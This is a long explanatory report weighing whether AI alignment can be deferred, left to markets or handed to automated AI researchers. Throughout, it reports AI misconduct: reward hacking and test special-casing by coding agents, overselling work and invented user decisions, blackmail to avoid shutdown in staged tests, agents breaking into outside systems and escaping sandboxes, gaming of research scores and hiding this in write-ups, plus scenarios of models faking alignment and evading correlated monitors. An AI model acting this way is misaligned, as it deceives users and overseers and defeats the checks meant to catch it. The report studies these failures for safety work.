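# Leaving AI alignment for later or to the market: the assumption and the arguments against it

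## What alignment is, and what it means to leave it for later

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee or cannot check. A system is misaligned when it acts against that intent without being asked to, as when a chatbot misleads its own user. Misuse, such as a fraudster asking a chatbot to help write convincing letters, is a different problem.

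Some definitions of alignment are more demanding than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts from more than 30 countries, defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human "intentions, values, or norms". It leaves open whether these are the developer's, the user's, a community's or society's. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a less demanding definition in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Where its specification is clear, an aligned system follows it exactly, and elsewhere it does what ordinary people would find reasonable. Barak wrote that nobody yet knew how to guarantee even this.

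The difficulty starts with how companies make these systems. Developers train a modern AI model rather than write its behaviour line by line. Training is an automatic process that adjusts the model over and over, strengthening whatever behaviour scores well on some measure. The measure is usually a stand-in for something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the standard cases: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests stands in for working code. When a system finds a way to score well without doing the thing the score stood for, researchers call it reward hacking.

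Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes, and a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to fix the bug. The project has automated tests, which run the shop's code and compare the results with the right answers, and one of them fails. The agent could correct the arithmetic, or it could add a line that returns the expected total whenever the test's basket appears. Either change makes the test pass, so the programmer sees a clean report, but the second leaves customers paying the wrong price.

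Agents sometimes do this on large projects. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, ranging from a file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature by itself. A second, hidden set tested the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. Every leading agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. One agent, told to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into something a machine can run), produced 2,900 lines that amounted to a table of memorised test inputs. That is reward hacking, but Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking. This seems too broad, since an agent that builds each part honestly but combines them badly has written bad code without cheating.

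To measure how often coding agents are misaligned in ordinary use, the research group Transluce had an AI judge examine 8,600 real coding sessions (*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, 2026). In a public collection of sessions, 1.8 per cent contained a severe case of the agent overselling its work, and 1.9 per cent contained a severe case of the agent weakening the checks on its work without permission. Both rates were close to zero in Transluce's own sessions, so they presumably depend a good deal on who uses the agent and for what. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a design and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen blank replies, so the agent invented sixteen decisions, wrote them into a file that other agents would treat as settled, and gave the user a summary of choices the user had never made.

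That user noticed, and somebody reversed the change. The same fault could go unnoticed where the stakes are higher. An AI company might assign an AI system to test whether its next, stronger model is safe to release. If training has favored work that looks thorough over work that is thorough, the company may get a reassuring report on a dangerous model and have no independent way to discover the error. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run experiments that bring out failures in AI agents. It stresses that these failures are not real-world incidents, but calls them "early warning signs" that developers should study and reduce before they give agents more authority.

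### Later, or first

Many people who build or study AI accept all this and still expect alignment to be solved along the way. This report uses "deferral" to mean going ahead with more capable systems on the expectation that their alignment will be solved afterwards. People who defer are not necessarily indifferent to alignment, and some work on it full time. The claim that alignment "will be solved" can mean quite different things, and the different versions fail in different ways.

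Leaving alignment for later can mean iterative deployment, in which developers release one version, watch what goes wrong and correct the next. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, believes "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". This approach works only if faults become visible while the damage is still small enough to repair.

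Leaving alignment for later can also mean leaving the research to AI systems. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That system can then work on the harder problem of how to align systems far cleverer than people. This plan depends on whether people can trust the system and whether it has enough time to do the research.

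Leaving alignment for later can also mean expecting customers and competition to make firms solve it. On this view, nobody wants to buy an assistant that lies about its work, so the firms that fix the lying will win. Barak describes a version in which people pay for more safety as AI enters more critical work, and finds "some truth" in it but rejects it because the market would act too slowly. Barak's example is commercial aviation, which had every reason to become safe but still took 50 years to cut its deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold. The argument also holds only if buyers can tell an aligned system from one that merely looks aligned.

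A person can hold all of these at once, and plenty do.

Others, by contrast, think nobody should build or use a more powerful system until there is good evidence that it will be aligned. The best-known advocate of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that developers will run out of time to learn from their mistakes before AI matches general human ability. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, holds a similar position on engineering grounds. According to Transformer, he thinks aligned AI is possible but will not arrive without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to what society accepts from, say, a nuclear reactor.

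Much of the practical difference between deferring alignment and making it a precondition is in who bears the burden of proof. Under deferral, development continues unless someone shows a danger, whereas a precondition stops it unless someone shows safety. The two rules may well agree when the evidence is good, but at present it is not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that whether today's safeguards will work on more capable systems "is unclear". Given that finding, the next system would go ahead under deferral but not under a precondition.

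### How much has to go right by itself

There is another way to cut the question, by how far beyond business as usual the world would have to go. A contributor to an online forum on AI safety has divided the idea of "alignment by default" into three theses, running from the boldest to the most modest:

- Ordinary techniques suffice. Developers label their data as well as they can, use the tools to hand (earlier AI models among them), and the result is aligned.
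- Ordinary techniques fall short, but market incentives make up the rest. Companies that compete to sell useful and reliable products end up solving alignment as a by-product.
- Markets fall short too, but familiar government policy closes the gap: liability law, safety standards, compulsory audits.

The author assigned rough probabilities of 15 per cent to ordinary techniques, 30 to markets, 20 to ordinary policy and 35 to "something more unusual". Since the four add up to 100, each figure is best read as what that step adds to the ones before it. On that reading, there is a 45 per cent chance that alignment turns out well without government action, a 65 per cent chance that it does so with ordinary policy, and a 35 per cent chance that nothing ordinary is enough.

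These are one person's guesses, and the author says that the categories blur into one another. Readers of the post questioned the market step. One asked why customers should add so much when AI researchers already have the strongest motive, which is not being killed by what they make. Another doubted that markets reward harmlessness at all. Such estimates can also change a lot in a short time. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The division into steps is useful mainly because people have to say which step they are relying on. A person who trusts the market and one who trusts liability law may both call themselves optimists but disagree about nearly everything a government should do.

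The question has become pressing because AI systems now do serious work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Leike says AI writes almost all the code for alignment research at Anthropic. Agents also act on real computer networks, and Rogero recounts that in July 2026 some of OpenAI's broke into outside systems, apparently to cheat on a test. Anthropic's best measure of alignment, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result, is "very imperfect", according to Leike. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

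### Products people can check, and systems they cannot

Much of the dispute arises because people use "alignment" in two senses. One is everyday product safety, meaning that an assistant does what its user wants, does not cheat on tests, and does not threaten anybody. The other is the alignment of later systems whose work people can no longer check. Those who say alignment is going well usually mean the first, and those who say it remains unsolved usually mean the second, so both can be right.

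In product safety, a person reads the record of what the model did, finds the fault, changes the training and checks again. This method has had successes. In staged tests in 2025, several leading models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Leike's team made training material aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the rate in Anthropic's tests fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and has stayed there in later models.

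The method works only if somebody can recognise the fault. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, bases the argument of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) on that condition. Hubinger thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", but worries that systems cleverer than their overseers may act in ways too complex to follow and make mistakes too subtle to catch. Overseers would then have no reliable way to find faults or check whether a fix had worked. Leike agrees, and says that the field is still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce.

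Hubinger has a further reason for doubt. Good behaviour in situations that people can check is reassuring about other situations only if the model behaves well for the right reasons. Suppose an AI system is trained to run a business for profit over several years. This training rewards gathering money and influence, and staying in operation. Hubinger fears that enough of it could produce a system with long-term goals of its own, which then behaves well during training to keep those goals. Training based only on results would not correct this, because the system's results would be good. Early in 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and by late 2025 still thought that developers had barely encountered it, because they had done so little training on tasks that long.

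There is a decent case that solving alignment for today's products would help a great deal with aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, in which case lessons learned now should carry over. Leike proposes the automated researcher as an intermediate step. It only has to be about as capable as a human expert, so human experts can still read its work and never have to judge a vastly superior system directly. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a March 2026 forum post by "plex", counters that making Claude friendly is a different achievement from making superintelligence safe to build, and asks people to keep track of which one is making progress.

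The two are harder to separate than these names suggest, because code that nobody has time to read gets about as much scrutiny as code that nobody could understand. Hubinger holds that people can still understand what current models do, and that they need help only when there is too much of it to check. That may not reassure the programmer with the online shop. Zhao and colleagues start from the observation that agents already write more code than any developer can review, which leaves the tests as the only check.

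In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, describes work near that border. Greenblatt reports that two of Anthropic's models, one of them its best aligned up to then by Leike's figures, regularly oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt was using them on unusually hard jobs with little supervision, so a typical customer would see less of this. The faults were worst where the results were hardest to check. Greenblatt thought it about 70 per cent likely that the behaviour would be much reduced within a year on jobs of comparable difficulty. Greenblatt also thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing one, a category that includes much of alignment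 research.

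## The case for fixing problems as they appear

Greenblatt forecasts that another year of work would greatly reduce the overselling and the unfinished jobs. Engineers expect most faulty products to improve in this way, and several prominent researchers expect the same of AI in general.

### No jet, no jet safety

In a 2023 interview with TIME (*Yann LeCun*), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks that underlie modern AI, answered the fear that a superintelligent system with one small mistake in it would take over as soon as somebody turned it on. He compared this to a plan in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it, which he said nobody would be stupid enough to do. Airliners became safe, he said, through decades of fine-tuning, much of it in engineering details that outsiders could not follow. He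 added that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes real expertise.

The case for fixing problems as they appear makes two claims. The first is that reliability comes from testing and refinement. The second is that engineers cannot work out how to make a machine safe before they know how it works, and that for superintelligent AI "we don't even have a good design". For example, someone who worried in 1850 about jet engines catching fire would have had nothing to test.

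The second claim depends on a low opinion of today's systems. LeCun called large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. If he is right, neither their faults nor the fixes reveal much about the systems people fear. LeCun's plan is to build safety in from the start, by hard-wiring objectives so that the system cannot produce an output that violates them. This is quite different from releasing a chatbot and patching it, and his confidence is largely in a machine that nobody has built.

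LeCun's position has changed little since. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but thinks this will take a few more conceptual breakthroughs. Even when AI systems are better scientists than their users, he expects them to work like a staff of research assistants, with people as "their boss". According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said at an event in Seoul in October 2026 that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

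Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about recent incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called them "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked, but the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were leaky. On this account, the remedy is a better sandbox, which is ordinary engineering. But models do not always do what people ask. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another model that got around its sandbox to do something its instructions had ruled out, though a tighter sandbox would have stopped that too.

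### Between harmless and unstoppable

Problems can be fixed as they appear only if there is a period when AI is strong enough to show its faults but too weak to do irreparable damage. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that there will be one. The three run Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate work with AI, and they are responding to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. They reply that this would follow only if AI went instantly from being too weak to resist control to being strong enough to destroy humanity. Most technologies develop gradually, and Barnett and colleagues see no reason why AI should not.

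They give Microsoft as an example of something between powerless and all-powerful. Nobody can switch it off like a tool, but it could not easily take over the world. They argue that AI systems will enter the same continuum, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and that during this period people can watch what goes wrong and correct it.

They make the same point with genetic engineering. Suppose people engineered their children to be more intelligent, generation after generation. The enhanced humans would eventually be able to defeat everyone else. But it would be odd to say that society had only one try at making this safe, because there would be many generations along the way to notice a problem and adjust.

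A middle period probably exists, but the genetic comparison makes it look longer than it is likely to be, since a human generation takes a couple of decades while AI companies release new models several times a year. The Microsoft comparison also has a weakness, because a system that can resist control in some circumstances may also be able to resist correction in those circumstances.

Barnett and colleagues also point to OpenAI's track record. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, its models became "dramatically more controllable", and no single discovery explains the change. OpenAI released models, saw problems and patched them. Barnett and colleagues also give a reason to expect patching to work. Yudkowsky and Soares liken training to evolution, which gave humans tastes, such as a love of ice cream, that nobody could have predicted from the pressure to reproduce. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution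 can act only on the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, while training adjusts every number inside the network directly. They therefore think training is closer to an upbringing, in which a child raised among people who all think it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely come to think so too.

A critic can say that AI is only pretending to behave well. Supporters of fixing problems as they appear compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely catch it plotting anything.

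That is a good answer to the claim that AIs are secretly plotting to kill everyone. It is weaker against the more modest worry that training rewards work that merely looks good, because there is specific evidence for that, and even Barnett and colleagues count reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. GPT-1 is also a low baseline. It wasn't trained to follow instructions and only continued the text it received, so almost any later model would look obedient beside it. The improvement since then is real, but it was in faults that people could see, and Hubinger is worried about hidden ones.

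### Slow adoption, and a risk that may be zero

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly enough to leave time for fixing problems as they appear. In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They accept that AI methods might improve very fast, but argue that a method affects the world only after somebody has turned it into a product and other people have reorganised their work around it, which takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the layout around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

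AI adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. The need for safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars needed over two decades of practice because each round of driving on real roads had to be safe enough to permit the next.

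One of their examples is a tool sold by Epic, a hospital software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant somebody had already spotted the problem. This is a good reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly, but the fault came to light only after hospitals had started using this one.

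Narayanan and Kapoor think that a badly misaligned system would fail long before anyone trusted it with much responsibility. If a robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system might instead pretend to be aligned until it had enough power to stop. They treat such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining the system's internals and using other AI systems to detect it. They emphasise defences outside the model, such as audits, access limits and automatic cut-offs, more than alignment itself.

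Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research may be able to show this. Their term fits the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the figure reflected what astronomers did not yet know, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, so more observation will not do much to settle it. Because they see misalignment as a speculative risk, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for research and make companies report failures. They oppose restrictions on who may build powerful AI, which would concentrate power and could make matters worse if AI turned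 out to be a normal technology.

A risk that is speculative in this sense can still be large. The asteroid might have been on course to hit, and a 2 per cent chance was reason enough to keep measuring. Observing an asteroid also does not change its path, whereas developers learn about more capable AI mostly by building it. Whether misalignment becomes catastrophic depends partly on what companies and governments do next, which makes the risk somewhat like the war as well.

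Several of the essay's speed limits have not lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI had only a modest effect on real software engineering, which is no longer true at the leading AI companies. They also expected AI to far surpass people at few mental tasks, as it had in chess. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) lists the proof among the causes of the current alarm.

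They can reply, as they have already written, that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. Mathematics can advance without tests on patients or roads, but a faster proof doesn't speed up a drug trial. This seems right about hospitals. However, it assumes that AI causes harm only after people adopt it, and no customer had adopted the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's version

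Iterative deployment is OpenAI's official approach. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post the company published around March 2025, describes this as a change of mind. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat today's weak systems with exaggerated caution, so OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 in case people misused it. It later came to see general intelligence as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, "the way to make the next system safe" is to learn from the current one, and releasing models helps safety because it reveals faults and gives society time to adapt.

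In the post, OpenAI also warns against assuming "alignment by default" and says lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only what it had produced. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, still objected to where the post put the burden of proof, which he thought tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

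OpenAI has since moved some of that burden onto developers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for results. The documents should ideally be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where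 the first limit should be or who would check. Even so, the company that did most to popularise fixing problems as they appear now proposes requiring safeguards in advance.

### What has to be true

The people who make this case disagree about a good deal, but the argument they share has four premises:

1. AI becomes more capable gradually, with no leap from harmless to unstoppable.
2. When a system is misaligned, people can see that it is, in tests or in early use.
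3. The damage from early failures is small enough to repair, or at least to survive.
4. There is enough time to understand and fix each fault before a much more capable system arrives.

Nobody needs to solve alignment in advance if all four hold, but if any one fails, a fault could go uncorrected and do lasting harm. Evidence from 2026 bears on all four.

The record so far mostly supports the expectation of gradual progress, since AI has passed through many intermediate stages and people have learned from them. But Landymore reports that Amodei fears AI may be close to building more powerful versions of itself without human involvement, which could make the remaining stages very short.

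OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is good evidence that failures can be noticed and fixed. The company's tests had missed the model's habit of working around restrictions, but staff noticed it during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored access. It reasonably concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This approach worked, however, because the model left traces that people could read and because little was at stake.

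Aviation gives the third premise weaker support than LeCun suggested. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that led to today's air safety. A defender can reply that flying was worth it. In the same interview, LeCun argued that society may choose to live with some risk of people misusing openly available AI for the sake of very large benefits, but he conceded that this reasoning does not work for anyone who thinks the risk is existential. An existential catastrophe would be far larger than a plane crash, which killed the people on one aircraft and left investigators to find the cause and an industry to act on their findings.

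Fixing problems as they appear also takes time, which the two largest AI companies now say they are short of. On the day OpenAI called for limits, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its alignment. Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly count such a delay as part of the method, since OpenAI's repairs also began with a pause. But then the method depends on companies being willing to pause, as well as on faults being visible.

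## The plan to have AI systems do the alignment research

If there is too little time to fix faults, one answer is to work faster. Alignment researchers are few and take years to train, whereas a company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of an AI system around the clock. Automated alignment research means using such systems to work out how to align later, more capable ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence and sketch how it would go:

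1. Developers build a system that can do the practical side of alignment research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that it isn't scheming, which here means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Human researchers and many copies of the system work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, and assemble the evidence on whether it is safe.
3. If the evidence is good enough, the developers put the successor to work, including on aligning the system after it.
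4. The cycle repeats. People hand over more of the research each time, and take their hands off most of it once the systems outperform them at every part.

The first system has to be trustworthy because it helps provide the evidence on whether the second is, and the second does the same for the third. Each step up in ability also has to be small enough for one generation to manage the next.

In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a version of this plan in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. "Minimal viable product" is a start-up term for the simplest version of a product that does its job, which here is speeding up alignment research. One reader thought this very important but saw "tons of ways" for delegation to fail, and wanted people to keep doing the research themselves, partly because that is a good way to learn how to automate it.

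In July 2023 OpenAI made the idea company policy. It set up a Superalignment team, co-led by Leike, promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power and gave it four years to work out how to align superintelligence. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike now thinks the automated researcher is close. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Claude runs standard experiments mostly by itself, reads most of the transcripts, and has passed the Anthropic alignment team's brainstorming interview. In an informal poll, the alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools.

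In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an argument for this route, even for someone pessimistic about superintelligence. He argues that building a trustworthy AI researcher of human ability is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could build the trustworthy researcher, and they might be able to build the researcher even if they couldn't align a superintelligence. The argument doesn't establish that they can do either.

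### Nine agents and a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested AI agents on the real research problem of finding better ways for a weak model to train a strong one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system smarter than they are.

Suppose the weak model can pick the better of two chatbot replies 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would do so 80 per cent of the time if it were trained on correct answers. The strong model is instead trained on the weak model's answers, which contain errors. The method scores 0 if the strong model then reaches 60 per cent, the same as the weak model, and 1 if it reaches 80 per cent. A result of 70 per cent closes half the gap and scores 0.5.

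Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Then they gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that scored its submissions. After five days, 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000, the agents had closed 97 per cent of the gap.

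Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the weak model was most confident about, then on the whole set. The agents did best when the researchers gave each a different, vague starting point. Without different starting points, they all soon settled on similar ideas. A fixed workflow also hurt their performance.

They also gamed the scoring, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

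- On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it.
- On coding problems, where the task was to judge whether a program worked, agents simply ran the program.
- Agents retrained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which gave away the correct label.

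The researchers disqualified the entries that cheated, but they let the agents submit as often as they liked. They concede that this let the agents practise on the final test, so the 97 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Better evidence comes from subjects the agents had not worked on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the trial, reports that the agents' best method closed 94 per cent of the gap in maths and 47 per cent in coding, the latter still twice the human result. Their second-best method closed 75 per cent in maths but made results worse in coding.

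When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the method gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they set up this trial poorly, and they tested only one idea. Still, the agents had learned to exploit quirks of the small models they were given. Anthropic also says it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it had a single number to improve.

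### Ten faults, and what the fixes cost

In a broader follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten known faults in small, openly available models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed methods and trained the model for about half an hour at a time. They received a score on three to five public tests, while one more test stayed hidden from them. They could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and another AI system read their code before each run.

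By Anthropic's count, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved scores on the hidden test, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' work with that of 28 people who had each spent at least a year in technical AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was hardly fair. People had up to eight hours to devise an idea and could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to how well they did.

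The trial closest to the plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, although Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of audit.

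The fixes in the main study also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are hard to put down to chance. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the check behind that statement would miss any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. If alignment means doing what users intend, a model that follows instructions less well is also less aligned.

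The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of it was rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of it produced a method that the team reported. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to hide, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring itself. They also note that agents cannot work on a fault that nobody has built a test for, and that some faults may appear only over days of work, which would make each attempt slow. The team did not check whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the kind of training Hubinger worries about.

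### Tuning, inventing and choosing

Both Anthropic studies gave agents a score to raise. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder task set by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models to come up with something as good as a training technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the technique, and each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

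GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 wrote in its working that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Newer models that had probably read about the human method in training still did not fully match it, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

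This test covered one invention and two models, but the write-ups matter for alignment whatever the score, because someone had to check every result by hand. The purpose of having AI systems do alignment research is to save that labour.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well a model chooses its next experiment, and the results were more encouraging. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight AI research tasks. On the other seven, it needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. With so few tasks, the true advantage could be much smaller or nearly twice as large.

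Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found no invented components. The human experts' submissions had none either, and most of them combined known methods. A lack of invention therefore needn't stop AI systems from doing useful alignment research, much of which also consists of carefully combining known methods.

The lack of a score may be a bigger obstacle. When the researchers hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though this could be chance with so few tasks. Models are also weaker at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance and about 77 per cent for another human researcher.

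These results will all soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Five checks with one blind spot

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that even if the agents become excellent researchers and none of them is scheming, the plan could still lead people to release a dangerous system that they believe is safe.

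Their argument starts from the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have a clear test of success, while fuzzy tasks don't, and experts may disagree about whether they were done well. Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. Researchers can't release a powerful system into a dangerous situation just to see whether it misbehaves, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about how the powerful system would behave.

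Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI systems to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. And agents produce so much work that reviewers will be tempted to skim it.

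The remaining problem is how to combine the evidence. Suppose five separate checks look for a fatal flaw in a new system, and each misses such a flaw 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent (about one in 3,000). If they miss the same flaws because they share a blind spot, the chance is 20 per cent.

A partial overlap is nearly as harmful. If half of each check's misses come from a shared blind spot, all five will miss the flaw about 10 per cent of the time, some 300 times the rate for independent checks. A sixth check of the same kind would barely help. Five passes look the same on paper whether or not the checks share a blind spot.

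Copies of one model share the same training and weights, so they are likely to share blind spots. A reader commenting on Leike's essay contrasts this with human science, arguing that science is reliable more because rival groups make different mistakes and criticise one another than because individual scientists judge well. The reader adds that an agent makes small judgement calls throughout its work, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can isolate the doubtful part and inspect it.

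Leike's partial answer is that human experts can still read the agents' work, and that researchers have found ways to score several areas of alignment, including the weak-to-strong problem. He adds that where models lack good judgement, they can try many ideas and repeat the promising experiments. This is a persuasive answer to random error, but repetition does not correct a shared blind spot. Leike also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending a good part of the year on them.

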